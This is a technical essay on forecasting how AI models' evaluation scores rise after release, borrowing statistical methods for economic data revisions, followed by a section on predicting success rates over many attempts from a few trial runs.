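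Real data would be much less tidy, and eight models might provide less information than eight quarters of output. One new scaffold can raise every model's score in the same month, so the eight revisions may largely reflect a single invention. The usual standard errors are calculated as if the revisions were independent, so they would make the evaluator too confident. It would help to include models released over several years and test whether a pattern found in the earlier models predicts revisions for the later ones.

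Real launch scores also contain random noise because a model's results vary between attempts. A model that was lucky at launch will tend to have a smaller revision, so the slope of revision against launch score can be negative even in log-odds. Repeating the original setup many times shows how much of the revision comes from luck.

Log-odds are also problematic at 0% and 100%, where they are infinite. A common remedy is to add half a success and half a failure to the results. A model with no successes in 10 attempts then has log-odds of −3.0, but one with no successes in 100 attempts has −5.3. If both later reach 10%, the second will appear to have gained far more, mainly because the evaluators ran more attempts at launch. For models that score close to zero, an evaluator should analyse the counts of successes and failures directly.

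### When the score is the best result so far

Many launch scores are the best result that the evaluators could find. Later searches can add successes but cannot remove the old ones, so neither account describes the revisions well. If F is the best score at launch and X is the best score from later searches, the revision is

R = max(0, X − F)

This is never negative, so its average is positive whenever there is any chance that a later search will do better.

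Suppose a scaffold's success rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 60%, and that evaluators make enough attempts to measure it exactly. If they try three scaffolds at launch, the best will score 55% on average. If other people later try three more, the best of the six will average 57.1%. The average revision is 2.1 points, although half the time there will be no gain.

Under the news account, revisions should average zero, and the launch score should not help predict them. Here, a model whose best launch score was 50% would gain 5.3 points on average, while one whose best was 59% would gain less than 0.1.

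The launch score in this example contains no measurement error, because the best scaffold really did perform that well. The revisions might well look like noise in a regression, since higher first scores have smaller revisions. But measurement errors go in both directions, and their size doesn't depend on what anyone does later. The revision here depends on how hard people keep searching. If they tried 30 more scaffolds instead of three, the average gain would be 4.4 points.

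The evaluators could remove the bias by publishing a forecast next to the score. If their best scaffold scored 50% and they expected others to try three more, they would forecast 55.3%. The final score would sometimes be higher than the forecast and sometimes lower, but the average error would be zero. In practice, they don't know the range of possible scaffolds or how many people will try, so they have to estimate how much to add to the score from earlier models.

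### Removing a known bias at its source

If a bias comes from the way an agency makes its estimates, the agency can change the method instead of correcting the result. The Federal Reserve did this with its index of industrial production, which measures the output of factories, mines and utilities. Croushore, citing Kennedy's *An analysis of revisions to the industrial production index* (1990), recounts that revisions to the index were predictable until the Federal Reserve changed how it compiled the data.

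Agencies need to keep checking for predictable patterns, because removing one doesn't rule out others. The Federal Reserve (2026) reviewed the revisions it makes when detailed manufacturing data arrive. From 1994 to 2022, these revisions lowered annual growth by an average of 0.4 percentage points, and their average size, ignoring direction, was 0.9 points. If the revisions are roughly normal and independent, those two averages imply a standard error of about 0.2 points, which puts the average revision about two standard errors below zero. This is borderline evidence that the earlier figures were too high, although the Federal Reserve calls them "essentially unbiased". The next revision, reported in the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026), raised growth for both 2023 and 2024.

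BLS has also changed how it forecasts jobs at firms that have just opened or closed, which its survey can't immediately capture. Its statistical model for these jobs now includes current survey results, and BLS has recalculated its estimates back to April 2025 in the same way. The preliminary revision for March 2026 was small, as one would hope after such a change, but a single revision can't show that the change caused it.

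AI evaluators can remove some biases in the same way. If models whose scores are still rising at the token cap consistently gain more after release, evaluators can raise the cap at launch. If a developer's scaffold consistently outperforms the evaluators' scaffold, they can include it in the launch evaluation. These changes are better than adding a fixed allowance to every score because they measure how much each model gains.

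The improvement also makes the old record less useful for predicting future revisions. Suppose past models' scores rose 10 points after release, and 6 of those points came from larger token budgets. Once the launch evaluation includes those budgets, an evaluator who still adds 10 points will count the 6 twice. The evaluator should estimate the remaining bias from models tested with the new method, or retest the old models with it if they are still available.

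## Correcting a launch score for the revision expected

If launch scores usually rise by a predictable amount, evaluators can add that amount to the next model's score at launch. The simplest correction is the average revision to earlier models' scores. It needs a margin of error because the next model's score may rise much more or much less than the average.

### Adding the average past revision

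Suppose a new model has a time horizon of 2 hours at launch, and its evaluators want to forecast its horizon a year later. They have launch scores and one-year scores for 12 earlier models. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Time horizons tend to grow by multiplication, so the evaluators measure each revision in doublings:

R = log₂(later horizon / launch horizon)

A model whose horizon rose from 1 hour to 3 hours gained about 1.6 doublings. The 12 revisions average +1.2 doublings, with a standard deviation of 0.9.

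Adding the average revision to the launch score gives the median forecast:

2 × 2^1.2 ≈ 4.6 hours

The forecast could be wrong because models differ from one another, and also because 12 models give only a rough estimate of the average. The standard error of that average is 0.9/√12, or about 0.26 doublings. Combining it with the differences between models gives the forecast a standard error of

0.9 × √(1 + 1/12) ≈ 0.937 doublings

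The 0.9 is itself an estimate from 12 models. To allow for this, the evaluators use Student's t-distribution, which makes large errors more likely than a normal distribution does. With 12 past models, 80% of outcomes should fall within 1.363 standard errors of the median, or 1.277 doublings. The 80% interval therefore runs from −0.077 to 2.477 doublings, which in hours is

2 × 2^−0.077 ≈ 1.9 and 2 × 2^2.477 ≈ 11.1

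A horizon of 8 hours would be two doublings above the launch score and 0.8 doublings, or 0.85 standard errors, above the median forecast. Under the t-distribution, the model therefore has about a 21% chance of exceeding 8 hours after a year.

A normal distribution with no allowance for the small sample would have given an interval of 2.1 to 10.2 hours and a 19% chance, so the allowance matters little here. It would matter more if the 12 revisions were not independent. If one new scaffold had raised most of the scores, the 12 models might provide only as much information as four independent ones, and the interval would be 1.5 to 14.4 hours.

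The calculation also gives an 11% chance that the later score will be below 2 hours. The score can fall if the evaluators retest the model and report whatever they find, but not if they keep the best score so far. In that case, they would need a distribution that excludes falls. They could treat the 12 past revisions as equally likely outcomes, although this would rule out any gain larger than those already seen.

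### Counting the launch error once

The forecast's margin of error already accounts for error in the launch score of 2 hours, because each past revision is the difference between two measured scores and so includes the error in its own launch score. If launch errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings, counting them twice would raise the forecast's standard deviation from 0.9 to √(0.9² + 0.4²), or 0.98, and widen the interval to between 1.7 and 12.1 hours.

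An adjustment makes sense only if the new launch score differs in precision from the old ones. Suppose the evaluators ran fewer attempts this time, and the launch error has a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings instead of 0.4. They should subtract the old error's variance from the total and add the new one's, which gives a standard deviation of √(0.9² − 0.4² + 0.7²), or about 1.07 doublings.

The choice of tasks causes a separate error. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. If evaluators use the same tasks at launch and a year later, and those tasks happen to suit the model, both scores will be too high and the revision may not reveal it. The spread of past revisions is enough to forecast a later score on those same tasks. To forecast performance on similar tasks in general, evaluators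 also have to add the error from task selection, but only once, because both scores share it.

### Letting the correction vary

A single average treats a model that had a careful launch evaluation like one that had a hasty one. Evaluators can instead fit an equation to the past revisions:

R = a + b·F + c·E + d + g·ln(1 + m) + u

where F is the launch score in doublings, E measures the effort put into elicitation at launch, d is an adjustment for the domain (such as cybersecurity), m is the number of months since release, and u is what remains unexplained. A negative b means that unusually high launch scores tend to rise less. One would expect c to be negative too, because evaluators who try harder at launch leave less for others to find. The logarithm makes gains come quickly at first and then slow down, which evaluators should check against their record.

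Economists use the same kind of equation. Kishor and Koenig (2005), in *VAR Estimation and Forecasting When Data Are Subject to Revision*, compared first estimates of annual US output growth from 1965 to 1998 with the figures published about five years later. The best-fitting line was

later figure = 0.56 + 0.89 × first estimate

A first estimate of 3% therefore becomes 3.2%, and one of −2% becomes −1.2%. But leaving out 1975 changed the line to 0.24 + 0.98 × first estimate, and the evidence that revisions were predictable was no longer statistically significant. An estimate of −2% would then become −1.7%. So most of the correction to a recession estimate came from a single unusual year, and recessions are when a forecaster would most want to rely on the correction.

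A record of 12 AI models is even easier to distort, so evaluators should choose one or two explanatory factors before they look at the revisions. In the invented example, suppose six of the models had a weak setup at launch and gained 1.8 doublings on average, while the six with a strong setup gained 0.6. The standard deviation within each group is about 0.68. If a new model has a launch horizon of 2 hours, measured with a weak setup, its median forecast is 7.0 hours and it has a 40% chance of exceeding 8 hours. With a strong setup, the median forecast is 3.0 hours and the chance is 4%. The earlier estimate of one in five averaged over both kinds of setup.

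### The Bank of England's method

The Bank of England has to set interest rates before Britain's statistics office has finished revising its figures. *A state space approach to extracting the signal from uncertain data* (Cunningham, Eklund and colleagues, 2007; published in a journal in 2012) describes a method for estimating what the figures will be once revised. According to *Extracting a better signal from uncertain data* (Cunningham and Jeffery, 2007), Bank staff used research of this kind to brief the committee that sets rates.

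The method starts with an equation for the published figure:

xₙ = y + cₙ + vₙ

where y is true growth in some quarter, xₙ is the estimate of it published n quarters later, cₙ is the average bias of estimates of that age, and vₙ is the remaining error. Both the bias and the variance of the error shrink as the estimate ages:

cₙ = c₁(1 + λ)ⁿ⁻¹

Var(vₙ) = σ²(1 + δ)ⁿ⁻¹

where λ and δ lie between −1 and 0. The idea that the variance fades in this way comes from Kapetanios and Yates, in *Estimating time-variation in measurement error from data revisions*. Errors in neighbouring quarters may be related, and an error may be correlated with true growth, which allows revisions to be a mixture of news and noise.

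Two more equations describe how growth usually behaves and how it relates to other indicators, such as business surveys:

yₜ = μ + A·yₜ₋₁ + eₜ

s = a + z·y + w

Here μ and A describe the usual pattern of growth from one quarter t to the next, and e is the unpredictable part. The survey result is s, z is how much s changes when growth rises by one point, and w is the error in s.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate these quantities in two steps. They first use a table of vintages to calculate how much each figure changed over the next 20 quarters. The average change at each age gives the bias and its rate of decay, and the spread of the changes gives σ² and δ. They then hold these values fixed and estimate the rest with a Kalman filter, a procedure that updates an estimate of a hidden quantity whenever new data arrive.

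The filter weights each source by its precision. If the errors are unrelated and last quarter's growth doesn't help predict this quarter's, the estimate is

ŷ = [μ/P + (xₙ − cₙ)/Vₙ + z(s − a)/W] / [1/P + 1/Vₙ + z²/W]

where P is the variance of true growth around its average, Vₙ is the variance of the error in the published figure, and W is the variance of the error in the survey.

Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to quarterly growth in UK investment from 1993 to 2006. They found that revisions to the first estimates varied about as much as growth itself but showed no significant bias, so the correction came entirely from the weighting. With their estimates (μ = 1.18, P = 3.22, V₁ = 3.58, z = 0.37 and W = 2.63), the simplified formula gives a weight of 48% to average growth, 43% to the first official figure and 8% to the survey. If the first figure showed growth of 5% and the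 survey pointed to average growth, the corrected estimate would be about 2.8%. After about 12 quarters the error variance has halved, which raises the weight on the official figure to 61%.

In a test using only the data available at the time, the corrected figures were closer than the official ones to the figures published 14 quarters later. But the evidence is weak. The usual statistical test favoured the method wherever the researchers could calculate it, but a version adjusted for small samples never did. In simulations, where the equations were correct by construction, the method reduced the error in first estimates by about 30% if errors were unrelated to true growth, but by only 10–17% if they behaved more like news, because there was less noise to remove.

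### Translating the equations to AI scores

| Term | Economic output | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| y | True growth in a quarter | Eventual capability for a stated user, budget and date |
| xₙ | Estimate at age n | Best score n months after release |
| cₙ | Average bias at that age | Average shortfall from elicitation that nobody has yet done |
| vₙ | Remaining error | Luck in testing, and differences between models in how much they gain |
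| μ and A | Usual pattern of growth | Trend in capability from one model to the next |
| s | Business survey | Scores on related tests, or expert forecasts |

In the table's terms, an average revision of +1.2 doublings means that launch scores have a bias of −1.2 as estimates of capability a year later. Because this bias decays, the correction should be smaller after a retest. Suppose that launch scores are on average 1.7 doublings below the level they would eventually approach, and that a tenth of the remaining shortfall disappears every month. The expected revision is then about 0.5 doublings after 3 months, 1.2 after 12 and 1.6 after 24. If the evaluators retest the model at 6 months and find a horizon of 3 hours, their estimate for 12 months should be 4.0 hours. This adds only the 0.4 doublings expected over the next 6 months, because the retest already includes the progress made in the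 first 6.

A corrected launch score can be averaged with a forecast from the trend across earlier models, weighting each estimate by its precision. Suppose the trend points to an eventual horizon of 8 hours, with a standard error of 1.2 doublings, and the corrected score points to 4.6 hours, with a standard error of 0.94 doublings. The weighted average is about 5.7 hours. This assumes that the two estimates have unrelated errors, but an unexpectedly good scaffold could make both too low.

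### Separating surprise from measurement error

Jacobs and van Norden (2011), in *Modeling data revisions*, divide the error in each published figure into news and noise:

xₙ = y + newsₙ + noiseₙ

Jacobs and van Norden allow that the true value may never be observed, so even an old figure keeps a margin of error, whereas earlier methods often treated a figure as true after a few revisions.

How evaluators should correct a launch score depends on whether later revisions are noise or news. If a high score is probably partly luck, the forecast should move towards the average for similar models. If the only uncertainty is whether someone will invent an unusually good scaffold, the median should stay where it is, and the interval should be wide enough to include the score that scaffold would produce. Clements and Galvão report that forecasters who ignore revisions get intervals that are too wide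 when the revisions are news and too narrow when they are noise.

Telling the two apart requires repeated measurements. *Can GDP measurement be further improved?* (Jacobs, Sarferaz and colleagues, 2018) combines two measures of US output, one based on spending and one on income. With one release of each, there are 5 statistics to estimate 6 unknowns, so there is no unique answer. With two releases of each, there are 14 statistics for 10 unknowns. This suggests that two evaluators who both test every AI model at launch would learn more about the source of their errors if they both tested every model again.

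Kishor and Koenig instead assume that official figures become efficient estimates after a fixed number of revisions. They first estimate how the economy behaves using only figures that have reached that stage. They then estimate how earlier figures differ from these, and use a Kalman filter to estimate what the latest figures will be at that stage before making a forecast. They object that ordinary forecasting "mixes apples and oranges", because it applies an equation fitted mostly to revised figures to unrevised ones.

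AI researchers can make the same mistake when they draw a trend through the latest score of every model. Suppose last year's best model had a horizon of 30 minutes at launch and has since reached 69 minutes, a gain of 1.2 doublings. This year's model launched with a horizon of 2 hours. Comparing the latest scores suggests that capability rose by 0.8 doublings in a year, but comparing the launch scores suggests 2 doublings. The trend seems to slow at the end only because the newest model hasn't had time to be revised.

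Kishor and Koenig tested their method on forecasts for 1992 to 2001. Compared with ordinary forecasting, it reduced the typical error by 33% for output growth in an equation that also used unemployment, by 7% for output growth in one that used consumption, and by 4% for employment growth. Treating all revisions as pure noise made the employment forecasts 32% worse than ignoring revisions. Each comparison used only ten forecasts, but they show that a correction based on the wrong account of the errors can be worse than no correction.

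Other tests have been less favourable to complicated methods. Clements and Galvão found that Kishor and Koenig's method did not outperform a simpler one for US output growth and inflation. The simpler method fits the forecasting equation to past figures taken at the same stage of revision as the forecaster's current ones. In simulations, even the method that matched how the data had been generated needed a fairly large sample to do better. An evaluator with a dozen past models should therefore compare launch scores with launch scores, add an average revision and perhaps adjust for one other factor. The full set of equations is more useful for deciding what to record.

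### Which assumptions carry over

The basic structure suits AI scores well if evaluators measure them in doublings or log-odds. A launch score can have an average bias and a random error, and it makes sense to give more weight to precise measurements. Several other assumptions need changing.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that growth fluctuates around a stable average. AI capability keeps rising, so evaluators should compare a new model with the trend at its release date rather than with the average of all past models. The Bank's method also relies on symmetrical errors, but a record of best scores can only rise. The method uses only the latest official figure, assuming the agency has kept everything useful from earlier ones. The latest score for an AI model may come from a weaker scaffold or a smaller token budget than an earlier score, so evaluators should keep both.

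An economic figure becomes more accurate over time because the agency collects more data on a schedule, but an AI score does so only if someone tests the model again. Elicitation effort since launch would therefore be a better measure of a score's age than months, but outsiders often can't observe it. A model that few people use may seem to have reached its limit when it has just had little further testing.

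The assumption most likely to fail is that future revisions will resemble past ones. Cunningham and colleagues warn that improvements at the statistics office could make revisions less predictable, and that old changes of method may be a poor guide to current errors. The Bank of England's 2007 slides on the method, *A State Space Approach to Extracting the Signal from Uncertain Data*, give an example from business investment. Large revisions in 1998 and 2001, which included a new classification system and new computer prices, dominated the record. Leaving out those years changed the corrected growth rate by up to 0.9 percentage points, which staff thought unlikely to affect policy. Changing how errors in neighbouring quarters were related changed the rate by up to 1.7 points, which they thought would probably affect it. Staff also compared one business survey with official figures for services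 and questioned whether the past correlation between the two had recently broken down.

AI evaluators should likewise leave method revisions out of the average, but they can't leave out real changes in how much models gain. One response is to let the size of revisions change over time. *Measuring Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (Dibiasi and Sarferaz, 2021) does this for output in 39 countries by letting the variances of the news and noise drift. Its estimates for the US show unusually large uncertainty in the mid-1970s and during the financial crisis. This method needs a much longer record than AI evaluators have.

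Another option is to give recent models more weight. If each of the 12 models counted 20% less than the next one released, the weighted average would be about as precise as an ordinary average of 8 models. That loss of precision may be acceptable if the older models' scores rose for reasons that no longer apply, but weighting can't reveal a change that began with the newest model.

### Pooling small samples

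Evaluators who need a correction for one domain may have very few past models to base it on. Suppose the new model's 2-hour horizon is for cyber tasks, and only three earlier models have had their cyber scores revised, by an average of 2.0 doublings. The forecast based on those three alone is 8 hours. Using the overall average of 1.2 doublings lowers it to 4.6 hours but ignores the evidence that cyber scores rise more.

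A hierarchical method gives an answer in between. It treats the average revision in each domain as one draw from a wider distribution and moves it towards the overall average:

domain estimate = w × domain average + (1 − w) × overall average

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

where n is the number of models in the domain, σ is the spread between models within a domain, and τ is the spread between the true averages of different domains. If σ is 0.9 and τ is 0.5, three models give a weight of 0.48. The expected revision is then about 1.6 doublings and the forecast 6.0 hours. With 12 cyber models, the weight would rise to 0.79. For a domain with no past models, the best estimate is the overall average, with a wider margin of error.

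Three or four domains are too few to estimate τ well. The forecast would be 4.9 hours if τ were 0.2 and 7.1 hours if τ were 1.0. The result would depend largely on the evaluators' prior assumption about how similar the domains are, so they should publish that assumption and show how the forecast changes under others.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, provide a general framework and software for hierarchical analysis of AI evaluations, intended to work even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. It estimates all the levels together using Bayesian statistics, which combine a prior assumption with the data. It can include the effects of different elicitation methods and compare tests run at different times. An evaluator could use it to forecast revisions with an equation such as

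log-odds of success = model's ability + task's easiness + revision (later tests only)

in which the revisions for each domain share a common distribution. Because the equation applies to individual successes and failures, the software can estimate how much of a launch score was luck and won't count that error twice. It also avoids the infinite log-odds that arise when a model fails every attempt.

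*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* supports this approach. It compares four statistical methods. Hierarchical Bayesian estimates of how reasoning affects an agent's score were a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as estimates made by resampling groups of results.

Results from other models can also correct scores that rank models correctly but are too high or too low. *HSPR* (2026) describes a hierarchical method that uses earlier agents' results to estimate a software agent's score on a full benchmark from a few tasks. One existing way of choosing a tenth of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro ranked models almost perfectly, but the average score on those tasks differed from the full score by nearly 23 percentage points. Using earlier agents' results works only if roughly the same tasks are easy and hard for the new agent.

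Revisions in one domain may also help predict those in another. *Modeling Multivariate Data Revisions* (Jacobs, Sarferaz and colleagues, 2013) found that estimating Swiss exports and imports together worked better than estimating them separately. Similarly, an early retest on programming tasks might show that a model's cyber score is about to rise, if the same scaffold helps with both.

However, adding levels to a hierarchical model doesn't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) used HiBayES to analyse tests of two models under different token limits, tools and prompts. Grouping tasks by benchmark fitted the data slightly better than also grouping the benchmarks by domain. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect, so a term for elicitation effort may be hard to estimate unless past setups differed greatly.

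The choice of statistical method can matter as much as the data. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) used five methods to estimate how much of the variation in benchmark results came from differences between agents. For a small version of SWE-bench Verified, the estimates ranged from 7% to 65%. For SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, all five estimates were about 5% or lower. Evaluators should therefore check that a pooled forecast stays about the same under other methods before they rely on it.

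### Two changes in opposite directions

Later revisions should shrink as launch evaluations improve, but newer models have gained more from extra computing power in cyber tests, which should have the opposite effect. The invented example shows how each change would affect the forecast for a model with a launch horizon of 2 hours.

| Basis for the correction | Expected revision (doublings) | Median forecast | 80% interval | Chance of exceeding 8 hours |
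|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 past models | 1.2 | 4.6 hours | 1.9–11.1 hours | 21% |
| Strong setup at launch | 0.6 | 3.0 hours | 1.5–6.1 hours | 4% |
| Strong setup, and 0.6 doublings more from computing | 1.2 | 4.6 hours | 2.3–9.2 hours | 15% |

If only the launch evaluation improves, the simple correction makes the forecast about 50% too high. If both things change by the amounts shown, the simple correction gives the right median by accident. Evaluators who saw the average revision stay at 1.2 doublings might then conclude that nothing had changed, and their forecasts would be wrong as soon as one of the trends stopped.

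They can measure the effect of better elicitation at launch by also running the old setup. Suppose the new model has a horizon of 2 hours with the new setup but only 1.3 hours with the old one. The past revisions all started from scores obtained with the old setup, so the correction belongs with the lower score:

1.3 × 2^1.2 ≈ 3.0 hours

This avoids guessing how much of the past revision the new setup already captures. But it assumes that other people would have found the new setup's gains within the year anyway. If they would have missed some of them, 3.0 hours is too low.

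Larger gains from extra computing are harder to allow for, because past models may never have shown them. When AISI raised its token cap 20-fold, the frontier horizon for cyber tasks at an 80% success rate rose from about 2 hours to 14, or 2.8 doublings. This compares two budgets and is not a revision over a year, but it shows how large the effect can be. Under the forecast based on all 12 past models, a rise of that size would have had only a 6% chance. Evaluators can't detect such a gain by refining the average of older models' revisions, so they have to run the new model at different budgets.

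## Predicting expensive runs from cheap ones

An evaluator testing for a new kind of danger may have no record of how earlier models' estimates were revised, but can still make a forecast from the new model's launch results. For example, after running the model ten times on each task, the evaluator can try to predict how many tasks it would solve within 1,000 attempts at each, which would cost 100 times as much to measure.

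### From ten attempts to two hundred

If a model succeeds on a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of completing a task on each attempt. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.99^10, or about 90%, so an evaluator who makes ten attempts will probably see no successes and may conclude that the model can't do the task. A user who makes 200 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success.

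The evaluator doesn't know p, and putting the observed success rate into this formula gives an answer that is too low on average. The standard estimator avoids this bias:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts, c is the number of successes, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. If a model succeeds in 2 of 20 attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 8,568/15,504, or about 45%. The simpler formula gives 41%.

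Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that this estimator needs at least k attempts at every task. To predict results for more attempts than that, an evaluator has to assume something about how success rates differ between tasks, because the average is not enough. Suppose a model has an average success rate of 1% on each of two tests with 100 tasks. If it succeeds 1% of the time on every task in the first test, it will solve about 87 of them within 200 attempts each. If it always solves one task in the second test and never solves the rest, it will solve only that one, however many attempts it gets.

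### Why failures fall slowly across a whole test

Earlier researchers had given models thousands of attempts at mathematics problems and at jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules. They found that average success usually followed a power law:

−log(average pass@k) ≈ a · k^(−b)

where a and b depend on the model and the test. Once the model solves most tasks, the left side is roughly the share it still fails. If b is 0.5, making ten times as many attempts cuts that share to about a third.

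*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) points out that the average across tasks improves much more slowly with repeated attempts than success on any single task. A model that solves a task on 10% of attempts has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row but only a 0.003% chance of failing 100 times in a row. The paper confirms that failure falls this quickly on individual tasks and shows that the hardest tasks slow the average. With more attempts, the model solves the easier tasks, and those that remain have lower and lower success rates.

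They proved that the average failure rate follows a power law in the number of attempts, k, if the density of tasks with a success rate near p is proportional to p^(b−1) when p is small. Under mild conditions, the reverse is also true. In the simplest case, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1), or about 9% after 10 attempts, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000.

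This also explains why jailbreaks of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, succeeded faster than a power law would predict. Every harmful request worked within the number of attempts allowed, so no group of very difficult requests slowed the average down.

Schaeffer and colleagues used this result to forecast pass@k. They fitted a distribution of success rates to the number of successes on each task, then calculated pass@k from it. On simulated data, where they knew the true value of b, their estimate had about a tenth of the relative error of the usual method, which fits a straight line on logarithmic axes. The usual method would have needed 100 to 10,000 times as much compute to match it. On real data, they showed only that the two methods roughly agreed when both used all the attempts, so the evidence that their method is more accurate comes from the simulations.

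### The Beta-Binomial method

Kazdan and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, found problems with both methods. The straight-line method treats the estimates for different values of k as independent, although they all come from the same attempts. Its slope can also hold only for small k, and it sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. The earlier distribution method put too much weight on very hard tasks, so it underestimated success at large k.

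Their replacement assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Given a task's success rate, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The researchers choose the α and β that make the observed successes most likely. The forecast is then

average failure after k attempts = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

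where B is a standard mathematical function, the beta function. Suppose α is 0.5 and β is 4.5, which gives an average success rate of 10%. The forecast is that the model will solve 45% of tasks within 10 attempts, 80% within 100 and 93% within 1,000. If every task had a success rate of exactly 10%, the model would solve 65% within 10 attempts and practically all of them within 100.

Kazdan and colleagues also give more attempts to harder tasks. Each new attempt goes to the task with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the task with the fewest attempts. The hardest tasks determine success at large k, so repeating a task that the model often solves adds little information.

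They tested the method on coding problems, mathematics problems and jailbreaks for which other researchers had recorded 10,000 attempts each. They used a small part of the data to forecast success for up to 1,000 attempts. Their forecasts were the most accurate in nearly every comparison, and for some models their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods' error.

They also ran a simulation with 64 tasks and only 256 attempts in total. The new method's typical error in pass@1000 was about 0.2 percentage points, or 0.4 points if every task got the same number of attempts. The earlier distribution method, with equal attempts, was off by about 17 points. But the simulated success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which suited the new method because a beta distribution can take that shape.

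All these forecasts assume that the chance of success stays the same from one attempt to the next. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the forecast.

### Why more tasks are no substitute for more attempts

Singh and Singh (2026) proved in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that testing a model on many more tasks generally doesn't remove the need for assumptions about hard tasks. If the evaluator makes n attempts per task, the results do not determine pass@k for any k greater than n, however many tasks there are.

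In an invented example, a model never solves half the tasks on test A and succeeds 40% of the time on the rest. On test B, it succeeds 10% of the time on four-fifths of the tasks and 60% of the time on the others.

| Result | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| No success in two attempts | 68% of tasks | 68% of tasks |
| One success | 24% | 24% |
| Two successes | 8% | 8% |
| Solved within 100 attempts | 50% | nearly 100% |

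An evaluator who makes two attempts per task can't tell these tests apart, even with a million tasks. With three attempts per task, the model would fail all three on 60.8% of the tasks in test A and 59.6% in test B, a difference that would take several thousand tasks to detect reliably.

If p is the model's success rate on a task, n attempts per task reveal the averages of p, p², up to pⁿ, but pass@k for k above n also depends on higher powers. Singh and Singh showed that for every such k, two distributions of success rates give identical results in n attempts but different values of pass@k. Usually a range of pass@k values fits the results equally well, though there are exceptions, such as a test on which the model always succeeds.

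To see how wide the range is in practice, they used public records of 10,000 attempts per problem by two Llama 3 models. They calculated what an evaluator would have seen with 16 or 64 attempts at each of an unlimited number of similar problems. They then found the lowest and highest failure rates at 1,000 attempts consistent with those results.

| Test and model | Failure rate after 1,000 attempts | Range left by 16 attempts | Range left by 64 attempts |
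|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics), Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 0.09–16.8% | 6.6–6.8% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 3.1% | 0.003–7.6% | 3.1–3.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), Llama 3 70B | 0.21% | 0.21–0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests (programming), Llama 3 70B | 71.3% | 50.3–77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 attempts, the highest possible failure rate was between 1.5 and over 2,600 times the lowest. These ratios can mislead an evaluator who is worried about the model succeeding. The ratio of over 2,600 comes from the larger model on MATH, which would solve between 92.5% and 99.997% of the problems, so an evaluator would treat it as highly capable either way. The ratio of 1.5 comes from CodeContests, where the model might solve anywhere from 22% to 50% of the problems. That uncertainty would be the more serious one if the problems were hacking tasks.

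Real evaluations have a limited number of tasks, which adds sampling error. Singh and Singh also calculated a simple 95% interval that allows for this error, using only the share of problems with no success in 16 attempts. For the smaller model on MATH, the interval typically ran from nearly zero to 42%. Even 64 attempts are not always enough. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the highest possible failure rate at 1,000 attempts would still be 22% above the lowest.

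The theorem shows that the Beta-Binomial method's forecasts depend on the assumed shape of the distribution, not that they are bad. Singh and Singh fitted the method to the results that 64 attempts would give. For this comparison, they allowed a small chance of success on problems that the model had failed 10,000 times, which lowers the CodeContests failure rate to 68.1%. The method predicted 72.3%. It also slightly overestimated the models' failure rates on MATH, predicting 8.7% and 4.3% when the best estimates were 6.6% and 3.0%.

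On GSM8K, the method predicted a failure rate of 0.001%, about 200 times too low. The model had solved one problem in only 13 of 10,000 attempts and each of the other 126 in more than 20% of attempts. A smooth curve fitted to these results assigned almost no probability to a single very hard problem. Even so, the predicted share of problems solved was within about 4 percentage points of the best estimate in all four cases. The method therefore seems accurate enough to forecast an average score, but not reliable enough to use when the danger depends on one unusually hard step.

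### Estimating rare successes from partial progress

If the model fails every attempt at every task, the data can't show whether its success rate is one in a thousand or zero. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2024 that evaluators divide such a task into milestones. The evaluator starts the model at each milestone as if it had completed the earlier ones, measures how often it reaches the next, and multiplies the results:

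P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × … × P(Mₙ given Mₙ₋₁)

If a task has four milestones and the model has a 10% chance of completing each, it will complete the whole task about once in 10,000 attempts. With 100 attempts at each milestone, an evaluator would see about ten successes at each and could estimate the overall rate to within a factor of about two.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, compared such estimates with the results of 100 complete runs on each of ten tasks, most of them from a benchmark for AI assistants. The milestone estimates worked well when the researchers counted a run as successful only if the model passed every milestone in order. The measured success rate then fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval on one task. When they counted any run that reached the right final answer as successful,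 the rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low.

The method misses successes that take a different route. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks in which each step depended on the one before, so the error could be larger on open-ended tasks. An attacker who can't get past a login page, for example, may find another way into the network.

They also tested a method in which an expert helps the model. At each step, the model proposes several actions, ranked from most to least probable, and the expert picks the first that seems useful. If the expert picks action number i, the evaluator multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). Even when the model's most probable action is always right, this halves the estimate at every step, so a model that would complete a ten-step task every time would appear to succeed about once in 1,000 attempts.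 In the tests, the estimates were always too low and had little relation to the actual success rates.

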